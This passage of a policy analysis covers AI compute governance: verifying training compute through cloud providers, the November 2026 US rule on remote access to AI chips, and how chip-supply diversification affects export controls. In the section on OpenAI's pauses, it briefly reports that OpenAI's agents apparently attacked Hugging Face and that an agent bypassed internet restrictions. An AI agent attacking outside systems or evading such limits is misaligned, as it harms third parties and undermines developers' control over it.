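The developer may be the only party that knows how much computing went into a model. The EU Act counts computing for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and California also counts later modifications. A developer could do this work at data centres run by different providers, so that each provider sees only part of the total. None of the three laws in the table requires cloud companies to confirm the developer's figure. Heim and colleagues' proposal would fill that gap, at least for developers that rent their computing.

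### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

Control over an operator's work can be selective, as a pause in training at OpenAI showed. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the behavior that scores well.

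OpenAI's pause covered only reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A ban on chip sales could not have been this selective, or stopped work on the chips that OpenAI was already using.

But OpenAI chose these pauses itself and decided when to end them. A cloud provider would have found them difficult to verify. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise a large initial training run, in which a model learns from a fixed body of data. But in reinforcement learning for agents, the model has to generate many attempts and may contact outside systems, so its network traffic could resemble the ordinary use of a finished model. The provider could easily have enforced an order to shut down all of OpenAI's chips, but it would have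 needed OpenAI's help to stop one kind of training and leave the rest running.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An external auditor could examine code and training plans that a cloud provider never sees, so in principle it could verify a pause like OpenAI's.

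However, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings would face bad publicity but no legal penalty under the accord. Five of the six signatories develop frontier models, and Nvidia supplies most of them with chips. Google is the only one of the largest American cloud companies that signed. The accord leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent large numbers of chips to OpenAI and Anthropic.

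### Laboratories without an outside provider

Heim and colleagues' plan works best when the developer and the provider are separate companies. But Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' chips, so under the plan Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Together, the three had slightly more than half of the five leading laboratories' computing power at the end of 2025.

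Renting compute does not guarantee that a laboratory and its cloud provider are independent of each other either. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that reported one of these laboratories could lose revenue from a customer and value on its investment. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

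They would therefore apply the same duties to a company's internal use of chips, so that it could not avoid those duties by saying it had no customer. They also suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections, licences for providers and a register of chip sales. The register would give a regulator a figure that did not come from the operator. If Nvidia's records showed 200,000 chips going to a company that reported 120,000, an inspector would know to look for the other 80,000.

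A sales register depends on chip supply staying concentrated, or at least within a government's reach. Because Google never sells most of its TPUs, a register of chip designers' sales would miss them, and the regulator would need records from Broadcom or TSMC. Neither a register nor a data center inspection would show what the chips were doing, so regulators would still need access to the company's internal logs and staff.

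These remedies are closer to bank supervision than to a KYC rule. Bank supervisors examine a bank's own books and can withdraw its licence. Supervision of this kind requires a regulator with enough experts to understand what they find, and AI laboratories are competing for many of the same people.

### The influence of a few large firms

A small group of companies is easier to supervise, but it can also organise more easily against a regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation that suits them, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. Each firm has a lot at stake and can afford lobbyists, while each of the millions of people in the public has only a little at stake.

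California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing promptly. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require operators to identify customers and has no shutdown requirements.

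Lobbying may not have decided the matter. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Large companies also do not always resist regulation. Microsoft had called for KYC checks on users of powerful AI infrastructure, as Egan and Heim note. But Microsoft can afford such checks more easily than a small rival, so its support is also consistent with Stigler's theory.

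One defence is to write precise rules, which leave companies less to negotiate over. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easier to apply without favouritism than a duty to behave "responsibly", though companies can still lobby over the number. Having several regulators also helps, because a company that wins a concession from the US federal government must still satisfy the EU and California if it wants to do business there, unless Congress overrides the state laws.

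Compliance costs could also protect companies that are already large. Heim and colleagues accept that new duties could raise barriers to entry and strengthen the hyperscalers. For developers, a high compute threshold should keep this effect small. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 83 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $165 million, so even $5 million of compliance work would add only 3%.

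The same reasoning is less reassuring for small cloud companies. A neocloud with one customer above the threshold may need much the same identity checks, monitoring software and legal advice as Amazon, which can spread the cost over many customers. It might instead turn away the customer, who would probably go to a hyperscaler. Heim and colleagues suggest that a public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop common standards and free software. This would make monitoring cheaper, but the company would still be legally liable for its mistakes.

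The most serious objection is that cloud providers and governments could abuse the power such regulation gives them. If every frontier developer has to rent from a handful of providers, and the law expects those providers to cut off rule-breakers, those providers gain an official reason to stop a competitor's work. Google already rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Governments could use a system built to find dangerous training runs to learn what foreign companies, or their political opponents, were developing. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that American authorities used surveillance law in 2022 to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

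Cloud companies already have much of this power. They can suspend customers under their own terms of service, often with little outside review. A law could limit that discretion by specifying when a provider may cut off a developer and giving the developer a right of appeal. Heim and colleagues propose both, and would have providers report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These safeguards would make abuse harder but do less about developers' dependence, since a developer that won its appeal after six months without chips might already have fallen too far behind.

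Customers who distrust the arrangement may also leave. If only the United States required these checks, a developer trying to avoid detection could rent from a provider elsewhere, and honest foreign customers might do the same to protect their privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report an allied country's customers to that country's own government. They also want international standards like those against money laundering, under which countries with weak controls face extra scrutiny. Governments that hope to attract data centres have less reason to join. The United States cannot order a foreign cloud company to check its customers, but it can deny that company American chips.

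## Using chip sales to bind data-centre operators: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the US government began to use chip exports to regulate foreign cloud companies. BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November. It took effect the same day, though the agency takes comments on such rules and may still revise it. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre must now find out whether the data centre rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. If it does, the shipment needs a licence.

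### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It took the same view of companies that let foreigners run software on an American server without downloading it.

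In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to most other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether a data-centre operator in Malaysia that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company had bought them for that company. Companies generally assumed it had not, and an article in National Law Review (2026) describes data centres being built in neighbouring countries to supply computing power to China.

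There seems to be no good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rented. BIS did not give one when announcing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The main evidence is indirect and comes from chip imports. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, as National Law Review notes, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. But import totals also include chips that smugglers later moved to China and chips used by other customers, so they cannot show how much Chinese companies rented.

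### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

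Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips in a group:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip,

added up over the types of chip. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 of them exceed the limit. BIS did not publish such conversions, but National Law Review worked out several.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the limit |
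|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low. The 95 eight-chip servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw 10.2 kilowatts each, or about one megawatt in total before cooling. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply. Egan and Heim's proposal for customer checks covered only customers who could train a leading model, while this rule also covers companies that want to train much smaller models or run finished ones.

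BIS counts the computing power that the restricted companies receive, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 to Chinese customers without needing a licence for its next shipment. If ten Chinese customers rented 100 each, their total of 1,000 would exceed the limit.

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centres", which are separate facilities that share resources and balance work as one system, even if the only link is digital. Operators therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of their own sites. But a Chinese company could presumably rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators for separate jobs, giving it 7,000 H100s without any operator crossing the threshold. The rule would let BIS respond by notifying particular companies in writing that they need a licence.

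The rule exempts a data centre from needing a licence for computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system is software designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. Software that generates new content does not qualify.

A ban on chip sales could not include this exception. The exception will be hard to police, because a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos one day and train a language model the next.

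### Finding out who the customer's customers are

Under export law, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. Before the new rule, this definition gave sellers some reason not to ask questions. Now a seller that cannot get answers may be in the same legal position as one that knows the chips will serve Chinese companies.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives an order for 2,000 B200s from a data-centre company in Japan.

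1. The server maker asks for records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. They must cover whether anyone in China or the other restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers.
2. If the records show that such customers have, or will have, more than 12 million TPP, the server maker must apply for a licence.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule treats this as a warning sign. BIS will presume that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.
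4. If the records raise no concerns, the server maker can ship without a licence. It must tell the data centre that a later change to a restricted use would need one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

BIS had already required licensed buyers of H200s in China to screen their remote users. The November rule extends a similar check to data centres worldwide and makes the seller responsible for obtaining the results. BIS can then ask the seller for information about a foreign company's customers without winning a legal dispute in that company's country.

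The checks must cover ownership because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through a subsidiary or a business it had recently spun off. They must also cover some customers with no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction extends to a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 800 H100s and licenses the resulting model to a firm in Shanghai, the seller of the data centre's next servers may therefore need a licence.

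The seller still learns only what the operator shows it. An operator loses its supply if it refuses to answer, but it may keep that supply by submitting convincing false records. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can help locate the chips, but the seller also needs to know who is renting them.

### Chips that are already installed

The licence requirement can also apply long after a sale. If a data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the operator then needs a licence even if it had no part in the original purchase.

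American export law often exempts foreign products that contain a small proportion of American parts. BIS removed that exemption here, so the rule still applies to chips built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Most AI operators would take that threat seriously. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, an operator that can buy no more chips will lose about 70% of its share of the total in a year. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese tenant on a long lease.

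### The five countries and the foundries

Besides renting chips, Chinese companies could get advanced computing power by having restricted chips diverted through another country, or by designing their own and having a foreign foundry make them. BIS tightened the controls on both routes in the same rule. Otherwise, some of the demand for rented chips would probably have moved to these routes.

To reduce diversion, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations, but the other law firms name only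 the other five countries.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Amazon can therefore expand a data centre in Singapore more easily than a local neocloud. This gives American hyperscalers an advantage in the countries where BIS is most worried about diversion, and more of the chips there may end up with operators that the American government can regulate directly.

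Despite the exception, American companies cannot rent freely to China. WilmerHale point out that section 744.24 has no exemption for foreign data centres that American companies run, so the limit of 12 million TPP would still apply to Amazon's Singapore data centre.

The part on foundries tightens the January 2025 rule, which let a foundry or packaging company attest that a chip had too few transistors to need a licence. The company can no longer do so for a designer that lacks BIS's approval or authorisation if the designer or its parent is in China or another country in the restricted groups. The foundry now needs a licence even for a chip with few transistors from such a designer, unless it can show another way that the chip is not controlled.

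Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some designers outside China too. Israeli companies, for example, cannot qualify as authorised designers because Israel is not in the groups of allied countries that the rule recognises, so they need individual approval.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt to influence operators through chip supply. BIS issued that rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and given the easiest access to operators that met its conditions. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

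The idea of approved operators came from BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an October 2024 rule that let preapproved data centres in certain countries receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule divided these operators into two groups, as JD Supra describes. Companies from listed allied countries could apply for "universal" status and build data centres in most of the world. Companies from other countries, except Macau and those under arms embargoes, could apply for "national" status. Both kinds would have had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff.

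Universal status also limited where an operator could put its chips. According to the copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile, an operator could install no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied countries. It had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country.

Under the old limit, smaller customers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half that, and WilmerHale expect more companies to cross it. But the old limit applied to a year's shipments to any customer, while a data centre with no Chinese users can now receive any number of chips without reaching the new one.

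The AI Diffusion Rule would have done more than the November rule to protect AI models from theft. Thieves can steal a model from a data centre that has no Chinese customers, but the November rule sets no security standard for such data centres and repeals the approval scheme that would have set one. In return, exporters to most countries avoid a worldwide quota system that allies had resented.

The earlier rule also partly covered data centres inside the United States. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a model. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS published guidance to help American cloud providers spot a foreign company that trained a model through its American subsidiary and then took the weights. In such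 a case, the weights might leave the country even though the chips stayed. The November rule removes the control on weights.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal question is whether BIS can regulate the use of a chip by controlling its export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. WilmerHale argues that the new rule seems to extend this power to a service, because it restricts foreign companies that rent out computing power but send the customer no hardware.

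BIS has a fairly good legal argument when a chip is being exported. Export law has long taken account of what a buyer will do with a product, and a licence requirement based on the buyer's customers could be another control of this kind. The service itself would remain outside export law, as BIS said in 2009, but the chip would need a licence because of its intended use. The argument is less convincing for a chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre for two years, because BIS then has to argue that signing a rental contract transfers the chip. Its regulations support this by defining a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, but the link to the export is much weaker.

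The 90-day deadline for existing services is even harder to defend. WilmerHale notes that the rule neither identifies which prohibition these operators would be breaking without a licence nor defines the "significant" computing power that subjects them to the deadline, though BIS apparently means the 12 million threshold.

BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal before the new rule. It now reads the phrase "for an entity" in the October 2023 control as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. On this reading, a data centre that rented all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company needed a licence for the chips, even though it would fall below the new threshold. BIS advises companies that broke the older requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant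 but contestable". A company could reasonably reply that BIS had said in two opinions that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had never publicly applied the 2023 wording in this way.

US agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

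BIS had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand its authority to restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through cloud services. That request is awkward for its present position, because BIS would have had less need of the bill if it already had the authority. But agencies sometimes seek legislation just to remove doubt, so the request does not prove that BIS lacked the power.

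The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence bill in December, but not this one. If it lapses when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Until a law or a court settles the question, operators may comply simply because they cannot risk losing their supply of chips.

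### Foreign chips and American data centres

The rule applies to foreign operators only if their chips are under American jurisdiction. Advanced chips from TSMC still are, because BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The remote-access rule also covers exports that involve no sale, so if Google ships its own TPUs to a data centre it runs in Singapore, the limit on Chinese users applies there.

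A Malaysian data centre that ran only Huawei chips would have no American supplier asking about its customers and no American shipments to lose. If it had no other American business, it could also ignore BIS's warning against using Ascend chips. The rule gives the United States less influence as such chips become better and easier to buy.

The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that installing a chip in one is not an export, and that a transfer within a country counts only if that country is foreign. The United States can regulate its own data centres directly, without relying on chip exports, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finished its separate proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The remote-access rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 B200s in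 Virginia, even if it could not rent them in Malaysia.

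## If chip supply diversifies while operators stay few

Nvidia could lose its dominance even if no new company starts running AI chips in large numbers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would still own most of the world's AI compute, but they would buy chips from more suppliers or design their own. How much control the American government would lose depends mostly on who makes the new chips and where.

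Chip supply can diversify in four ways. More companies can design chips and have TSMC make them. Foundries in allied countries, such as Samsung's in South Korea, can take work from TSMC. Factories outside American control can produce more, as SMIC, China's leading foundry, does for Huawei. And AI developers can move to hardware that works differently from a GPU. Total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure in American export law, may not measure such hardware accurately.

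| Change | Export licences | Tracking of exported chips | Laws on domestic operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| More designers using TSMC | Still apply, to more products | Each designer needs its own mechanism | Unaffected |
| More foundries in allied countries | Apply while the plants use American tools | Depends on the designer, as before | Unaffected |
| Production outside American reach | Apply only to imported memory and machines | No hold | Apply only to chips used at home |
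| Hardware unlike a GPU | May miss the chip | May miss the chip | Need a new way to count computing |

### More designers using TSMC

Most of the diversification so far comes from new designs that TSMC manufactures. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. If both rates continued, custom chips would rise from about 28% of AI servers in 2026 to 32% in 2027 and not pass half until 2031.

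Google has gone furthest, developing seven generations of TPU with Broadcom since 2014. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of the chips. Demand now comes from nearly 100 customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), and Google's parent company expects TPU revenue to rise substantially in 2027.

Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium chips by December 2025 and has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The $25 billion a year that Amazon reports for its chip business overstates its position in AI because the figure includes Graviton, an ordinary server processor.

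Broadcom makes it easier for other companies to follow. OpenAI, which had never made a chip, signed up in October 2025 for ten gigawatts of custom accelerators. Meta, Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, are also customers. Broadcom's chief executive told investors that its revenue from AI chips could exceed $100 billion in 2027. That revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter to February 2026. Broadcom has an incentive to give investors an optimistic sales target, but it also reports $73 billion of orders in hand.

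Like Nvidia, AMD sells its chips on the open market. Epoch AI estimates that these chips brought in roughly $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 4% of Nvidia's revenue at the time. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other small rivals had begun to win over customers by November 2026.

Several attempts have failed or stalled. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo chip, Intel missed a modest sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi chips in 2024, and Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran AI services at scale. Meta says its own chips do not replace Nvidia's, and it has ordered millions more from Nvidia.

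Export licences work about as well for these chips as for Nvidia's. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,614 × 8 ≈ 36,900, close to that of Nvidia's B200. Amazon's Trainium3 has a TPP of 2,517 × 8 ≈ 20,100, just under the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China, and its memory bandwidth is also low enough to qualify. If Amazon sells Trainium3 openly, it could probably seek the terms Nvidia got for the H200.

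The extra work is administrative. BIS would have more products to classify and more sales teams to supervise, some of them trying to win their first large customers. Tracking would also cost more because each designer's chips would need a separate mechanism.

### More foundries in allied countries

TSMC makes the custom chips for all the large cloud companies, so a shift to other foundries has barely begun. If a quarter of this work moved to Samsung, American export law would still apply, because Samsung's plants also use American machines. Intel's American plants are under direct American jurisdiction, but export rules would not cover chips made there for data centres in the United States, because those chips would never cross a border.

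Several foundries would be harder to supervise than one. Even a single foundry can easily miss a disguised customer, as TSMC did with Sophgo, whose order matched a part found in a Huawei processor. A front company that TSMC refused could try Samsung, which would not know about the refusal unless TSMC or BIS told it. The South Korean government would also gain a say over controls that Washington now works out mainly with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

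Governments accept these costs because a war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of AI chips, including those for American operators.

### Production outside American reach

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 of the older 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, relying mainly on the research firm SemiAnalysis. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had previously relied on TSMC for processor dies and on imports for high-bandwidth memory.

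Epoch's estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the AI compute sold worldwide that year. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that uses SMIC, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, equivalent to perhaps 29,000 H100s. Huawei's own figures are inconclusive. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the company had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", large groups of linked 910C chips, by September 2026, but does not give the number of chips in each.

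Company plans and analysts' forecasts point to fast growth for Chinese chipmakers. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs in 2026 and that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast a 90% share for Chinese chips. But Chinese makers could reach that share while producing fairly few chips if American ones were scarce enough.

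Output depends partly on yield, the share of the dies on a wafer that work:

processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per processor.

Huawei and SMIC do not publish their yields, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a wafer has room for 80 dies and each processor needs two working dies, one wafer gives 16 processors at a yield of 40% and 24 at a yield of 60%. In this example, SMIC could raise its output of processors by half without buying more chipmaking machines. Export controls on those machines would do little to prevent such an increase.

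Memory seems to be a tighter limit for now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026. Huawei uses its own memory design in the Ascend 950 chips but does not name the manufacturer. ChangXin Memory Technologies planned to switch 20% of its ordinary memory capacity to high-bandwidth memory in 2026, according to *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* (OhmyNews).

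*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which American rules bar both firms from selling to China. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. One broker said the price of a unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

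Other evidence of a shortage is easier to trust. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. In February 2027, Huawei will present a new memory design with twice as many data connections as its Korean competitors' latest generation. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* notes that the design needs very precise alignment between layers, which makes a good yield harder to achieve.

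Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make, but they give the United States no say over who gets the chips and no way to learn how they are used.

### Hardware that TPP measures badly

TPP measures TPUs and Trainium chips fairly well, because they do the same multiplications and additions as a GPU. It is a poor guide to performance when memory limits the chip, and BIS's January ceiling on memory bandwidth only partly addresses this.

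Huawei's Ascend 950 design performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000, and comes in two versions. OhmyNews gives the memory bandwidth as 1,600 gigabytes a second for the 950PR and 4,000 for the 950DT. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. If those take up 70 gigabytes, the fastest that each chip can write for a single user is

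950PR: 1,600 / 70 ≈ 23 tokens a second

950DT: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second.

The two chips have the same TPP, but one is two and a half times as fast at this task. The 950DT also has more memory bandwidth than an H100, although the H100 has almost twice its TPP. Developers can reduce the need for bandwidth by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data the chip has to read.

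Chips also differ in how much of their peak speed they achieve. Ironwood's peak is about 8% below that of a comparable Nvidia Blackwell chip. But SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on common AI models, while GPUs sustain 70–80%. At those rates, Ironwood would do 4–19% more useful work than the Blackwell chip. Both rates are far above the 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed for a training run, so they probably describe favourable conditions.

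TPP could fail more seriously for chips that have little in common with a GPU. The export rule ignores speed gained by skipping zeros, so it would underrate a chip built mainly to skip them. A chip that calculated with analogue voltages might have no definite bit length to use in the formula. Such designs are rare. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips it does not track make up less than 10% of global AI computing power.

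Some AI research already runs on ordinary consumer machines. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 998 mentions of Apple's chips in research papers in 2026, against 472 for AMD's and 213 for Huawei's Ascend 910. Mentions measure how many researchers use a chip, so a study on one Mac counts as much as a training run on 10,000 GPUs.

### How many companies a tracking mandate must bind

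Suppose Nvidia's share of new AI compute falls from 60% to 30%, and the United States wants a chip-tracking mandate on designers to cover 90% of new compute. The other shares in this example are invented, and the first two columns leave out Chinese production for simplicity.

| Designer | Today, all chips from TSMC (%) | Nvidia at 30%, all chips from TSMC (%) | Nvidia at 30%, a fifth of chips from SMIC (%) |
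|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Google | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Amazon | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| AMD | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Other TSMC customers | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Huawei | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Cambricon | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With Nvidia at 60%, the mandate has to bind three companies, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon together have 91%. With Nvidia at 30% and all chips still coming from TSMC, it has to bind six. The five largest have 30 + 25 + 15 + 10 + 7 = 87%, and Meta brings the total to 92%.

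Six companies are still few enough to regulate. The United States could also cover every chip with one order, forbidding TSMC to make AI chips for data centres without an approved tracking mechanism. But a foundry can measure a die much more easily than it can judge whether the die's security features work, so someone would still have to test each company's design.

If SMIC makes a fifth of the chips, the mandate cannot reach 90%. Binding every designer that uses TSMC would cover 80%, and the United States has no practical legal way to bind the rest. If China joined the scheme, six companies would again be enough, because Nvidia, Google, Huawei, Amazon, AMD and Microsoft together account for exactly 90%.

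The Herfindahl-Hirschman index barely reflects this loss of control. Measured by manufacturer, it falls from 10,000 to 80² + 20² = 6,800, which competition authorities would still call extremely concentrated.

The untracked fifth would also be large in absolute terms. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold in a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the new chips would be about 9 million H100-equivalents, five times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chinese designers' share is still far below a fifth, and the memory shortage makes a quick rise unlikely.

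### Operators that design their own chips

Neither export licensing nor the Chip Security Act covers a TPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan and Google installs in Iowa. Google also decides which firmware the chip accepts and can issue the key that proves its identity. A regulator checking whether all of Google's TPUs are accounted for would therefore be relying on Google to vouch for its own chips.

Technical proof is also weaker when the operator controls the hardware. Barnett notes that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to copy a model out of secure hardware. The same is probably true of forging a report on what a chip has run, since an outsider has to break the chip's security, while the designer may only have to sign different firmware.

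The best independent check is in the records of companies further up the supply chain: Broadcom, TSMC and the three memory makers. An Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, in eight stacks of 24 gigabytes. If the memory makers' records showed 8 million stacks going into Ironwood chips, there should be about a million chips. If Google declared 800,000, an inspector could ask about the other 200,000, allowing for spares and faulty parts. The United States would probably need a domestic law to make companies hand over these records for chips used at home.

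Vertical integration also weakens the government's ability to punish a domestic operator by ordering Nvidia to stop supplying it. Such an order would do little to an operator with its own chips, so the government would have to order Broadcom or TSMC to stop instead.

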